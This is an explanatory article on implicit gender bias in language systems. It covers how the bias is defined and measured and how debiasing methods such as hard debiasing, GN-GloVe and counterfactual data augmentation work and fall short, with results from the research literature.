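# Implicit Gender Bias in Language Systems: How It Is Detected, How It Is Reduced, and Why It Is Harder to Find than Explicit Bias

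## What gender bias in a language system is, and what makes it implicit

A language system is software that reads or produces human language, such as a translation service, a program that ranks job applications, or a chat assistant. These systems learn from very large amounts of text written by people, and along with grammar and facts they pick up how people habitually write about women and men. Some of the resulting bias is easy to find. A filter with a list of words and phrases can stop "women are bad at maths", because the sentence names a group and attributes a defect to it. The same filter lets through one reference letter that says "she was a delight to have in the lab" and another that says "he was a brilliant researcher". Both letters give praise, and the slight shows only when they are compared, so a reader who sees just one of them has nothing to object to.

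### Bias and the harm it does

*Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Gaut and colleagues, 2019), a review of early work, defines gender bias as a preference or prejudice toward one gender over the other. For testing software, it is more useful to define it as a systematic difference in how a system represents or treats people that depends on gender and that the task does not warrant. A program that translates "I am happy" into French needs the speaker's gender to choose between "heureux" and "heureuse", so the task warrants using it, but a program that ranks engineers does not need to know their gender.

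Sun and colleagues use a distinction that the researcher Kate Crawford drew in a 2017 talk. Harms of allocation arise when a system distributes something unfairly, as when a résumé filter prefers men to women with the same record. Harms of representation arise when a system portrays a group in a way that diminishes it. In one of their examples, a program translates "He is a nurse. She is a doctor." into Hungarian, whose pronoun does not mark gender, and then back into English as "She is a nurse. He is a doctor." This is a harm of representation because the program has switched the pronouns to fit a stereotype.

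Van der Wal (2026), in *Taking a Step Back*, a doctoral thesis on bias in language models, gives two reasons to count such rewriting as a harm, even in a world where most nurses are women. The training text is a skewed sample that over-represents some voices, and a widely used model helps form the expectations it supposedly mirrors. On this account, the harm comes from repetition across millions of exchanges and seldom from a single output, which also makes it hard to trace.

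The line between allocation and representation bias is not firm. Sun and colleagues write that allocation bias shows when a model performs better on data from the majority gender, yet their table of examples lists speech recognition that works better for male voices under representation. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, also classify unequal performance under representation, along with stereotyping, erasure and four other kinds. They divide allocation into direct discrimination, which treats people differently because of their group, and indirect discrimination, which does so through proxies while the procedure looks neutral. Much of the research on implicit bias is about indirect discrimination in this sense.

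*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) criticises researchers for often not saying which harm they have in mind. It compared the stated motives of 146 papers on bias in language technology with what those papers measured. Of these, 16% gave only a vague reason or none, and 32% showed no apparent ethical concern, often treating bias as a problem of accuracy. Harms of allocation were among the motives of 21%, but only four papers proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Papers usually measured stereotypes in a model's internals and justified doing so by imagining a hiring program that might later use the model. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state what behaviour is harmful, to whom and why, and to treat harms of representation as harmful in their own right. A method that is said to have "removed" bias can reduce the quantity its inventors measured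 without reducing the harm they gave as their reason.

### What there is to measure

A language model is a program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text or fill a gap in it. It turns each word or passage into a representation, which is a long list of numbers called a vector. Researchers also call the vectors inside a running model activations. The simplest representation is the word embedding, a single fixed vector for each word. A program learns embeddings from the words that occur near each word, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors, and the vectors also reflect social habits in the text. *Transcending the "Male Code"* (Seaborn, Chandra and Fabre, 2023) cites a study of embeddings from more than 630 billion words of internet text, in which the supposedly neutral "person" and "people" were more strongly associated with "man" and "men" than with words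 for women. Newer models compute a new vector for a word in each context, but they still start from embeddings.

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as abusive and harmless comments. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's vector representations to test whether they contain some piece of information. If a probe can identify whether a biography describes a woman from the vectors alone, the vectors encode gender. This doesn't show that the model uses that information. Van der Wal points out that a probe may detect gender information that doesn't contribute to biased output, and may miss information that does if the model spreads it widely enough.

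After a chat model has learned to predict text, post-training shapes how it answers and what it declines to say, partly by rewarding the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Post-training can make biased output rarer, but van der Wal warns that the model may still encode the associations and look unbiased because it has learned to suppress certain completions. Many models now also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can inspect this text too, but a consideration can influence the answer without appearing in the written reasoning.

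The basic test for explicit bias is simple. A tester takes a sentence such as "He went to the park", changes "he" to "she", and gives the system both versions. Two inputs that differ only in the gender they signal are called a counterfactual pair, and a system that ignores gender where it should will treat both the same. To test a classifier for abusive comments, the tester runs many pairs and compares the classifier's error rates on the original and swapped versions, both for harmless comments it flags and for abusive comments it misses.

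Even in a gender-swap test, an average score can hide bias. Sun and colleagues imagine a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. It correctly links women to "secretary" 60% of the time and men 20%, and the figures are reversed for "doctor". Women and men both average 40% across the two occupations, so the program seems fair even though its errors follow the stereotype. Testers therefore have to compare the results for each occupation separately. Engineers also use gender swapping to reduce bias, by adding the altered sentences to the training data.

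The test needs a gendered word to swap, and some languages do not have one. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that "He was timid" and "She was timid" both become "Hän oli arka" in Finnish, which has a single pronoun for everyone, so there is nothing to compare. In Spanish, nouns have grammatical gender and their modifiers must agree with them, so swapping one word means changing several others. English seems easier by comparison, but only when the text contains an explicit gender cue, such as "he", "she", "husband", "Ms" or a telling first name. Even then, a swap may find nothing. If "she" is changed to "he" in "she was a delight to have in the lab", a program that rates how positive a sentence is could well give the same score as before. The bias was in the choice of "delight", which a person or program made when writing the sentence, and the swap leaves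 that word unchanged.

### Three meanings of "implicit"

Researchers use "implicit" for bias that escapes tests of this sort, but they apply the word to quite different things.

In one sense, implicit bias is a property of text. A sentence can slight a gender without using any word that would appear on a list of offensive terms. *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, a survey by Lin and Li (2025), contrasts "women are weak" with "women cry", which leaves the reader to infer the weakness. Biased text need not mention women at all. An example is a remark about a writer's looks posted under her article on tax policy. Lin and Li also print letters that a model wrote for two students, both aged 22 and at the same university. The model wrote that Kelly, whom the prompt identified as female, was "a pleasure to work with" and had strong interpersonal skills, and that Joseph was "a natural leader and role model".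 One such pair proves little, since a model's wording varies from run to run. The measure that Lin and Li describe therefore uses whole collections of letters. A classifier scores every letter for a quality such as formality or positivity, and the tester divides the difference between the average scores for men and women by the variation expected from chance. This method can detect differences only in the qualities that the tester chose to score.

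Implicitly gendered wording can also affect allocation. Seaborn and colleagues cite research in which masculine-sounding language in job advertisements attracted more men and put off women who knew they were qualified.

"Implicit" can also describe the information a system acts on. The word "receptionist" and a habit of hedging are implicit gender cues. Neither states a gender, but both are statistically associated with women, and a model trained on enough text will have learned the association. A system that responds to such cues can treat women and men differently even after every name and pronoun has been removed, which Gallegos and colleagues call indirect discrimination. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tests models with questions that convey a person's group through associated characteristics, whereas older tests name the group. When the text did not contain enough information to settle the answer,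 all eight models with downloadable weights relied on stereotypes more under implicit cues than under explicit ones, with a median gap of 0.25 on the test's bias score. When the text did settle the answer, the bias scores were small. The result pools several kinds of social group, so it does not give the size of the gap for gender alone, but it suggests that naming the group prompts a model to avoid stereotypes.

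The remaining use comes from psychology, where the Implicit Association Test infers people's associations from how fast they sort words, without asking for their opinions. Applied to models, "implicit" refers to a gap between what a model states about groups and what it does. In Lin and Li's example, a chat model rejects the premise when asked whether men are better leaders, then favours men for a leadership post. The link between group and trait that appears in such choices is an implicit association. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4, then among the strongest models, showed no bias on three established benchmarks but did show it on tests modelled on the psychological one. The paper adds that it does not mean to attribute a human mind to the model. This caution is sensible, because implicit bias in people is supposed to be unintentional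 and beyond control, while calling a model's bias implicit requires only that two measurements disagree.

Explicit and implicit measures of bias can disagree in either direction. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) applied one of each to GPT-4 in several languages. In English, the model scored low on explicit bias and high on implicit bias, which is consistent with a model that avoids openly biased statements but retains biased associations. However, gender was still among the most biased dimensions on the explicit measure, while age was the least biased on that measure and the most biased on the implicit one. A low score on one kind of test is therefore poor evidence about the other.

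Of the eight cases in the following sections, only the study of comments without gendered words is about implicit wording. Five concern implicit cues. In the work on word embeddings and on swapped training text, the stereotyped words around the gendered ones remain after treatment. The other three involve biographies stripped of names and pronouns, requests in a style more common among women, and models that must pick a gender for someone whose gender the text doesn't give and use the person's occupation as a hint. The other two cases, the word-association tests on chat models and the résumé screening, concern the gap between statement and conduct.

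### Two genders

Nearly all of this research compares women with men. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) covers 304 papers, and the first failing it lists in the field is the treatment of gender as a binary variable. *Theories of "Gender" in NLP Bias Research* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, 2022) examined 176 articles and found that more than 93% worked with two gender categories. It also found that researchers increasingly acknowledge that gender is more complicated, but very few account for this in their experiments. *ProText* (2026) finds that most work still deals with the male/female binary and with people whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth.

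Part of the reason is that a swap test with two values is easy to build. Such a test also makes assumptions about gender. Sun and colleagues give "he gave birth" as an example of the nonsense that careless swapping produces, though the sentence can be true of a transgender man. Calado, in *Some Myths About Bias*, objects more generally that methods based on word vectors idealise the relation between genders as symmetrical, so that fairness means equal distance from two poles.

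In *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) measured how 16 openly available models handle terms such as "nonbinary" and "transgender". They gave each model openings such as "The person who has testosterone is" and recorded the probability of various continuations. No model ranked any of these terms above both "a man" and "a woman" for any of the ten sex characteristics tested. Because rare words get low probabilities anyway, they also compared the terms with 47 random nouns, including "windscreen" and "courthouse". One model, T5-3B, consistently gave "nonbinary", "transgender" and three similar terms a lower probability than the typical noun on that list. The association between sex characteristics and the two conventional genders was stronger in larger models (a rank correlation of 0.89). These models were trained to predict text and had no post-training,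 so a chat assistant might well word its answers differently.

The most direct consequence for users is misgendering, or referring to a person with a pronoun or title that does not match their gender. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) describes models as reliable with "he" and "she" but less accurate and less consistent with singular "they" and with neopronouns, which are recently coined pronouns that are rare in training text. A test that only swaps "he" for "she" cannot detect these errors.

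## Removing the gender direction from word embeddings

In the mid-2010s, researchers were using word embeddings in programs for tasks ranging from web search to reading CVs. Part of their appeal was that arithmetic works on the vectors. The difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the difference between "king" and "queen", so a program can complete "man is to king as woman is to ..." by adding and subtracting. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) showed that the same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ..." with "homemaker". The vectors came from word2vec, a program that had learned 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases from Google News articles, many of them by professional journalists. The paper illustrates a possible harm with two hypothetical student web pages that are identical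 except for the names John and Mary. A search engine that relied on these vectors could rank John's page higher for "computer science", because computing terms lie closer to male names.

### Finding the direction

If "she" and "he" differ only in gender, subtracting one vector from the other should give the direction of gender. But any single pair is noisy, since a word like "man" also occurs in "oh man!" and "man the station". So Bolukbasi and colleagues used ten pairs, including she/he, mother/father, daughter/son and Mary/John. They computed the ten differences and applied principal component analysis, a standard way to find the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. A single direction accounted for most of the variation, and they took it as the gender direction, *g*.

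With *g* and every word vector scaled to length 1, the bias of a word *w* is its projection on *g*, written *w·g*. To compute it, a program multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The answer equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is zero when *w* is at right angles to *g* and grows, with a plus or minus sign, as *w* leans toward one gender. For a whole embedding, the paper averages over the words that ought to be neutral:

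DirectBias = average of |cos(*w*, *g*)|^*c* over all neutral words *w*

The exponent *c* sets how strict the measure is. At *c* = 0 any overlap with *g* counts in full, and at *c* = 1 it counts in proportion to its size. For 327 occupations and *c* = 1, the measured bias was 0.08. The occupations with the most female projections were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those with the most male projections were maestro, skipper and protégé. US crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was had a moderate rank correlation of 0.51 with the projections.

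### Neutralise, then equalise

Words like "queen" and "brother" should keep their gender, so the method needs a list of words to leave unchanged. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to pick 218 gender-specific words, then trained a classifier to find more in the full vocabulary, bringing the list to 6,449. They treated all other words as gender-neutral.

The first step, neutralising, subtracts from each neutral word the part that lies along *g* and stretches what is left back to length 1:

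*w′* = (*w* − (*w·g*)*g*) / ‖*w* − (*w·g*)*g*‖

Afterwards *w′·g* = 0 for every neutral word. That still leaves "babysit" closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", because those two words differ in more than their position along *g*. Equalising deals with this. For a pair *a* and *b*, let *ν* be the average of the two vectors with its gender part removed. The new vectors are

*a′* = *ν* + √(1 − ‖*ν*‖²) *g*  and  *b′* = *ν* − √(1 − ‖*ν*‖²) *g*

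The pair now differs only along *g*. A neutralised word has no component along *g*, so it is equally similar to both members: *w′·a′* = *w′·ν* = *w′·b′*. Equalising a pair also erases some real distinctions between its words. For example, English speakers "grandfather" a regulation but never "grandmother" one.

Researchers call the two steps together hard debiasing. To test it, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated the 150 best analogies to she/he before and after debiasing and asked crowd workers which ones reflected a stereotype. The share judged stereotypical fell from 19% to 6%. For example, the original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to ..." with "nurse", and the debiased one completed it with "physician". Scores on standard tests of embedding quality barely changed.

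Analogies are weak evidence, though, both for the bias and for its removal. The appendix to Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper explains that the usual analogy program is not allowed to return a word from the question, because the nearest answer is often one of those words. The program therefore cannot complete "man is to doctor as woman is to ..." with "doctor". The paper's own generator looks for pairs of different words, so it too always produces a contrast. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) accepts that embeddings contain human biases but argues that analogies have exaggerated some of them and perhaps hidden others.

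### Confining gender to one coordinate

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, had two objections to hard debiasing. Any mistake by the classifier that picks the neutral words carries over into the result, and fields such as medicine need some of the gender information that the method deletes. Their alternative, GN-GloVe, changes the training of GloVe, a program that learns embeddings from counts of how often words occur near each other. It reserves one coordinate of each vector for gender and tries to keep gender out of all the others. Training minimises the sum

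*J* = *G* + 0.8 *D* + 0.8 *E*

*G* is the ordinary GloVe error, which measures how badly the vectors reproduce the counts. *D* is the negative of the distance between the male words' total and the female words' total on the reserved coordinate, so the sum shrinks as "father" and "mother" move apart there. To compute *E*, the program averages the differences between male and female words in the remaining coordinates to get a direction *v*, then adds up the squared projections of all neutral words on *v*, so *E* grows when a neutral word leans toward either gender. Anyone who wants vectors without gender can drop the reserved coordinate afterwards.

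The average projection of occupation words on the he–she direction was 0.080 for ordinary GloVe, 0.052 for GN-GloVe and 0.019 for hard debiasing. Zhao and colleagues also trained a program to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and tested it on WinoBias, which contains sentences such as "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous". Half of the sentences fit a gender stereotype, and the other half are the same sentences with the pronoun switched. With ordinary GloVe, the program scored 30.2 points higher on the stereotyped half. The gap was 20.5 points with GN-GloVe, 16.1 when its reserved coordinate was dropped, and 15.7 with hard debiasing. GN-GloVe removed less bias than hard debiasing on both measures, but it was better at telling words gendered by definition from words gendered by stereotype. Given four word pairs, it picked one like waiter/waitress as the match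 for he/she 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for hard debiasing.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

A measure of bias that does not need a gender direction came from psychology. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the Implicit Association Test to vectors, with closeness in the embedding in place of a person's sorting speed. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses four lists of words. In one version, *X* holds male names such as John and Paul, *Y* holds female names such as Amy and Joan, *A* holds career words such as "salary" and "office", and *B* holds family words such as "home" and "wedding". For each name *w* the test computes how much closer it lies to career than to family:

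*s*(*w*) = average of cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − average of cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*

The effect size compares the two groups of names:

*d* = (average of *s* over *X* − average of *s* over *Y*) / standard deviation of *s* over all the names

To see whether chance could explain the difference, the test repeatedly divides the names at random into two equal groups. The p-value is the fraction of these divisions in which the random groups differ by more than the real ones.

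The career–family effect size was 1.81 in GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text, and 0.72 among 38,797 people who took the psychological test online. Caliskan and colleagues point out that the two numbers cannot be compared directly, because the "subjects" of WEAT are words. Compared with male words, female words were also closer to the arts than to mathematics (1.06) or science (1.24). In a related test on 50 occupations, an occupation's association with female words correlated at 0.90 with the share of women among its US workers in 2015.

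WEAT, which became the most common association test for embeddings, has mathematical faults. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved that it can show a bias where there is none if the words in *A* are more frequent in the training text than those in *B*. This matters less for gender than for other topics, since "man" and "woman" or "boy" and "girl" are about equally common. The choice of words matters more. When each list holds one word, the standard deviation is exactly half the difference between the two scores, so even a tiny difference gives an effect size of 2 or −2, the largest possible values. Ethayarajh and colleagues found "door" significantly more male than "curtain" when they used "masculine" and "feminine" as the gender words, but significantly more female when they used "woman" and "man".

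Another problem is that WEAT scores may not predict bias in software that uses the embeddings. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) found that bias measured in embeddings does not correlate with bias in applications. It notes that Caliskan and colleagues designed WEAT to show that embeddings reproduce human associations, and that later researchers used it to predict bias without a clear argument for doing so.

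### What stays behind when the direction is gone

A toy embedding with two coordinates illustrates what remains after hard debiasing. The first coordinate represents gender, with negative values for female. The second represents the rest of a word's usual context, and in this example it is high for jobs that people associate with women.

| Word | Before | Gender set to zero | Rescaled to length 1 |
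|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| receptionist | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0, 0.87) | (0, 1) |
| captain | (0.6, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) | (0, −1) |

All three words now project to zero on the gender direction, so DirectBias is zero. But "nurse" and "receptionist" are still close together (their cosine rose from 0.99 to 1), and "captain" is still at the opposite end. A program that had learned from past hiring decisions to rank captains above nurses could also rank captains above receptionists without using the first coordinate. In a real embedding, hard debiasing removes only one of 300 directions, and any of the other 299 may be correlated with gender in this way.

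Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed the problem and named it "indirect bias". Their example was that "receptionist" lies much closer to "softball" than to "football", apparently because both "receptionist" and "softball" have female associations. They measured how much of the similarity between two words *w* and *v* is due to gender by removing the gender direction from both, which gives *w*⊥ and *v*⊥, and checking how much similarity is lost:

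*β*(*w*, *v*) = (*w·v* − cos(*w*⊥, *v*⊥)) / *w·v*

For "receptionist" and "softball", *β* was 67%. After hard debiasing, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations closest to the softball end of the scale, but "bookkeeper", also one of the most female occupations by projection, was still fourth. The paper describes the improvement as promising but hard to quantify without a known right answer.

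Like the method, the formula misses gender bias in coordinates that correlate with gender but lie outside the gender direction. *β* measures only the similarity that disappears when the gender direction is removed. In the toy embedding, *β* for "nurse" and "receptionist" is (0.99 − 1)/0.99, or about −0.01, which would mean that gender has nothing to do with their similarity.

### Gonen and Goldberg's experiments

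In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) measured how much gender information remained in real embeddings after each of the two treatments. They first removed words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen". They labelled the remaining words male or female by their projection onto the gender direction in the untreated embedding, then looked for traces of those labels in the treated one.

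One experiment used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the vectors of the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two groups by closeness alone. Groups unrelated to gender would match the male and female labels about 50% of the time. Another experiment trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words to predict each word's label from its vector, then tested it on the other 4,000. The paper also proposed a new measure, bias by neighbours, which is the share of a word's nearest neighbours that had a male label. If the debiasing had worked, this share would no longer depend on the word's own original bias.

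| Test | Word2vec, untreated | After hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier recovers gender | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Original bias and male neighbours, all words (correlation) | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Original bias and male neighbours, professions (correlation) | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

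The original bias of a word was still easy to recover in every case. GN-GloVe looked better than the other treatment when the algorithm grouped words by closeness, but worse when a classifier could learn from labelled examples, so neither test alone would have given a fair ranking.

Gonen and Goldberg then repeated three of the WEAT comparisons with male and female first names, because the treatments had already dealt with words such as "girl" and "brother". Male and female names still differed in their associations with career versus family, mathematics versus the arts, and science versus the arts. The p-values for the three comparisons were 0, 0.00016 and 0.0467 after hard debiasing, and 0.000077, 0.00031 and 0.0064 for GN-GloVe. All six are below the conventional threshold of 0.05, though 0.0467 is only just below it. The paper gives no effect sizes for these tests, so they do not show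 how far the associations had weakened.

A proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues helps explain the result. They showed that, for embeddings such as word2vec's and GloVe's, removing a gender subspace can be equivalent to training on text in which every neutral word is equally associated with both members of each defining pair. The guarantee holds only for the pairs that define the subspace. A word balanced between "man" and "woman" may still lean toward "policeman" over "policewoman", because the difference between the second pair's vectors may not point in the same direction as the difference between the first pair's. The proof also requires removing every direction that the pairs span and keeping the vectors at their original lengths, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed a single direction and scaled all vectors to length 1.

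The clustering figures need some caution because the words would partly group together by topic even in an embedding free of stereotypes. The most female words on Gonen and Goldberg's list include "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male include "rookie" and "training camp". George, Chew and Needell (2023) raise this objection in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*. They point out that nobody knows how scattered the words should be, so a score of 50% is not obviously the right target. The figures for professions are less open to this objection because the definition of a job title doesn't include gender, though "nurse" and "midwife" could still group together because the jobs are similar.

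Gonen and Goldberg argued that the practical danger came from associations between words that are not openly gendered. A résumé classifier could still learn these associations from embeddings after the gender direction had been removed.

### Methods aimed at the neighbours

Later researchers tried to improve on Gonen and Goldberg's test results. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, suspected that word frequency was distorting the gender direction. To check, they duplicated the sentences containing "boy" in the training text and retrained GloVe. The difference between "boy" and "girl" changed in length by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman". Their method removes one of the embedding's dominant directions, which tend to encode frequency, before it applies hard debiasing. On the largest set of biased words, clusters matched gender 100% of the time in ordinary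 GloVe, 68.1% after hard debiasing and 59.5% after Double-Hard Debias.

This large apparent improvement was partly built in, because Wang and colleagues tried removing each direction and kept the one that gave the lowest clustering accuracy. On WEAT, which they did not use to choose the direction, the career–family effect size fell from 1.81 to 1.53 and remained highly significant. Hard debiasing alone had already reduced it to 1.55. Their clustering scores for hard-debiased word2vec vectors, between 74% and 80%, are also well below Gonen and Goldberg's 92.5%, which suggests that the measure is sensitive to the set-up.

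In *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020) introduced RAN-Debias, a method that targets a word's neighbours directly. It gives each neutral word a new vector that balances three aims: moving away from any of its 100 nearest neighbours with *β* above 0.05, staying close to its old position, and having no projection on the gender direction. Staying close gets six times the weight of either of the other aims, to protect the word's meaning. In ordinary GloVe, "mother" was the 27th nearest neighbour of "nurse". "Mother" dropped to 71st after hard debiasing and 144th after RAN-Debias, while "midwife" stayed in second place.

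With RAN-Debias vectors, the gap on WinoBias shrank from 30.2 points to 0.4. The score on sentences that contradict the stereotype rose from 46.0 to 61.8, and the score on sentences that fit it fell from 76.2 to 61.4. Kumar and colleagues reasonably interpret the drop as the loss of answers the program had got right by guessing from gender. Of the replies to Gonen and Goldberg, RAN-Debias has the best evidence of an effect on a working program. Still, it uses *β* to choose which neighbours to push away, so it can miss a pair whose similarity does not depend on the gender direction, such as "nurse" and "receptionist" in the toy example.

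Adversarial debiasing trains the embedding alongside a second program, the adversary, which tries to predict each word's gender projection from its vector. The training penalises the embedding whenever the adversary succeeds. Gonen and Goldberg had expected this method to be as superficial as the others but did not test it. *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings* (Kenna, 2021) tested it and found that clusters matched gender 66% of the time, against 88.9% for the projection method, and that the neighbour correlation was 0.431, against 0.693. The embedding was trained on a single book, *Metamorphosis*, in which 1,312 distinct words occurred at least twice. It remained unclear whether the advantage would hold for an embedding of practical size.

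George and colleagues traced the problem to the word counts. Suppose a text describes male engineers as handsome three times as often as female ones, and two thirds of its engineers are men. "Handsome" and "engineer" will then occur together more often than they would if half the engineers were women, and an embedding will place them closer, even though nobody holds the stereotype that engineers are handsome. If the rate for women is 1, the average over all engineers is ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 1 = 7/3, and with equal numbers of men and women it would be 2. The count should therefore be multiplied by 6/7. Their method makes such corrections throughout the text before any vectors are computed. It infers the gender of a passage from all the nearby words, since most passages contain no "he" or "she". The method reduced some of the indirect stereotypes they tested but slightly lowered the quality of the embedding.

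By then, models such as BERT and GPT were already replacing static embeddings. In these models, a word's vector depends on its context, so engineers no longer had a single table of vectors to correct once and reuse. Researchers still used the idea of a gender direction, removing one direction after another from a text's representation until a simple classifier could no longer detect gender in it. Later, they also edited the activations of chat models as they ran.

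## Training on text with the gendered words swapped

Engineers can also reduce bias by changing the text before training, which works for any model that learns from text. If "he" occurs near "engineer" more often than "she" does, a program can add a copy of every sentence with the genders reversed, so that both pronouns appear equally often in each context. Two research groups developed this method separately in 2018, and both tested it on coreference resolution, the task of deciding which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. The task is a good test because each sentence has a correct answer, and a program that relies on stereotypes can get it wrong.

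### WinoBias before and after swapping

In "The doctor hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed", the overwhelmed person is the doctor. The answer stays the same when "she" replaces "he", but a program trained on text where most doctors are male and most secretaries are female may now choose the secretary. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the WinoBias test, which has 3,160 sentences of this kind about 40 occupations. US labour statistics determine which pairings count as stereotypical (2% of carpenters and 90% of nurses were women). Some sentences, like the one about the doctor, require knowledge of the world. Others can be resolved by grammar alone. In "The lawyer called the receptionist and thanked her for the help", "her" cannot be the lawyer because English would then need "herself".

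All three programs that Zhao and colleagues tested scored higher on sentences that fit a stereotype than on sentences that contradicted one, by an average of 21.1 F1 points. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a program misses a correct link or makes a wrong one. One likely cause was OntoNotes, the text collection that such programs were usually trained on. Over 80% of the entities referred to with a gendered pronoun in OntoNotes are male, and mentions of males are more than twice as likely as mentions of females to include a job title.

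To balance the collection, crowd workers rewrote phrases to refer to the other gender, and the researchers derived swapping rules from the edits. The researchers also replaced names with codes. With both changes, "John went to his house" became "E1 went to her house". The table gives the results for a neural program, the best published system at the time, on the sentences that require knowledge of the world.

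| Treatment | Fits stereotype | Contradicts stereotype | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 |
| Name codes and hard-debiased embeddings | 67.2 | 59.3 | 7.9 |
| Name codes and swapped copies | 65.1 | 59.2 | 5.9 |
| All three | 63.9 | 62.8 | 1.1 |

Name codes alone narrowed the gap by only about five points, so most of the improvement came from the other two treatments. On sentences held back for a final test, all three treatments together reduced the gap from 27.2 points to 2.1, and the score on ordinary text fell by less than a point. As with RAN-Debias, part of the narrowing came from lower scores on the stereotypical sentences.

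WinoBias can show that a program is biased, but a program that passes may still be biased in ways its sentences do not cover. The sentences are also unusually hard. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the genders in ordinary OntoNotes text, the neural program's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9, which suggests that it relied on gender mainly when the text gave it few other clues.

### The swap as an algorithm

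Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, named the method counterfactual data augmentation and defined it for any task. Let *D* be a collection of texts *x* with correct answers *y*, and let *c* be the function that swaps gendered words. The new training set is

*D′* = *D* ∪ {(*c*(*x*), *y*) for every (*x*, *y*) in *D*}

The answer *y* stays the same, so a model that gives different answers to the two versions must get at least one of them wrong. In practice, the procedure has four steps:

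1. Compile a list of gendered pairs, such as he/she, actor/actress and king/queen. The list in this case had 124 pairs.
2. Replace every listed word in the text with its partner.
3. Repair the grammar. "Her" must become "him" in "I saw her" but "his" in "her book", so the program first checks the word's part of speech. Lu and colleagues also left a gendered word alone if it referred to a named person, to avoid turning Queen Elizabeth into King Elizabeth.
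4. Add the altered copy to the original text. A later variant puts it in place of the original.

Bias was measured by comparing how strongly a program linked "he" and "she" to each occupation in templates such as "The [occupation] ran because he was late". The average difference, ignoring its sign, was 3.00 in one coreference program. It fell to 2.03 with hard debiasing, 1.03 with swapping and 0.51 with both, and accuracy hardly changed. The two methods do not always combine well. In a program that kept adjusting its embeddings during training, swapping together with hard debiasing before and after training reversed the bias, from 2.74 in favour of men to 2.89 in favour of women.

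These scores somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the same kind of swap produced the training copies and the test sentences. The grammar repairs also made swapping less effective. In a small language model, plain swapping reduced the measured bias by 85%, compared with 46% for the version that made exceptions for named people.

### First names

*It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) showed how the exception for named people can reinforce the bias that swapping is meant to reduce. If a text introduces Tom and continues, "He is a successful and powerful executive", the copy keeps "he" because it refers to a named person. The enlarged collection then contains the link between "he" and "executive" twice.

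Hall Maudslay and colleagues swapped the names too. Each name needs a partner that is about as common and about as strongly tied to the other gender. If the program replaced James with the much rarer Sybil, "Sybil" would occur almost entirely in contexts written about men and would become a new male marker. If it paired John with Taylor, which both men and women use, some men called Taylor would become John without changing gender. The researchers used US Social Security records to plot each name by how often men and women had it, then used an algorithm to find the 2,500 pairs with the smallest total distance between partners. A separate program distinguished names such as Rose and Mark from the ordinary words.

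They also stopped duplicating the text, because doubling a collection makes almost every word count even and leaves no word that occurs just once. The program swaps the gendered words in about half the documents, chosen at random, and discards the originals of those documents. Swapping whole documents keeps a person's gender consistent from one sentence to the next.

In embeddings trained on news text, mathematics was more strongly associated with male words than the arts were, with an effect size of 1.32 on the Word Embedding Association Test. Swapping gendered words reduced this to 0.67, and swapping names as well reduced it to −0.19. The career–family effect, which the test measures with first names, fell only from 1.74 to 1.45. The method worked less well on Wikipedia, where the mathematics–arts effect was still 1.05. But swapping preserved legitimate knowledge of gender. On news text,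 untreated embeddings got 9.3% of analogies such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece" wrong. The swapped versions made fewer errors, while the best hard-debiased embeddings got 27.1% wrong.

The list of word pairs is a source of bias. It pairs "manager" with "manageress", which treats "manager" as male, although the word is now neutral. Words such as "breastfeed" have no partner.

### Languages with grammatical gender

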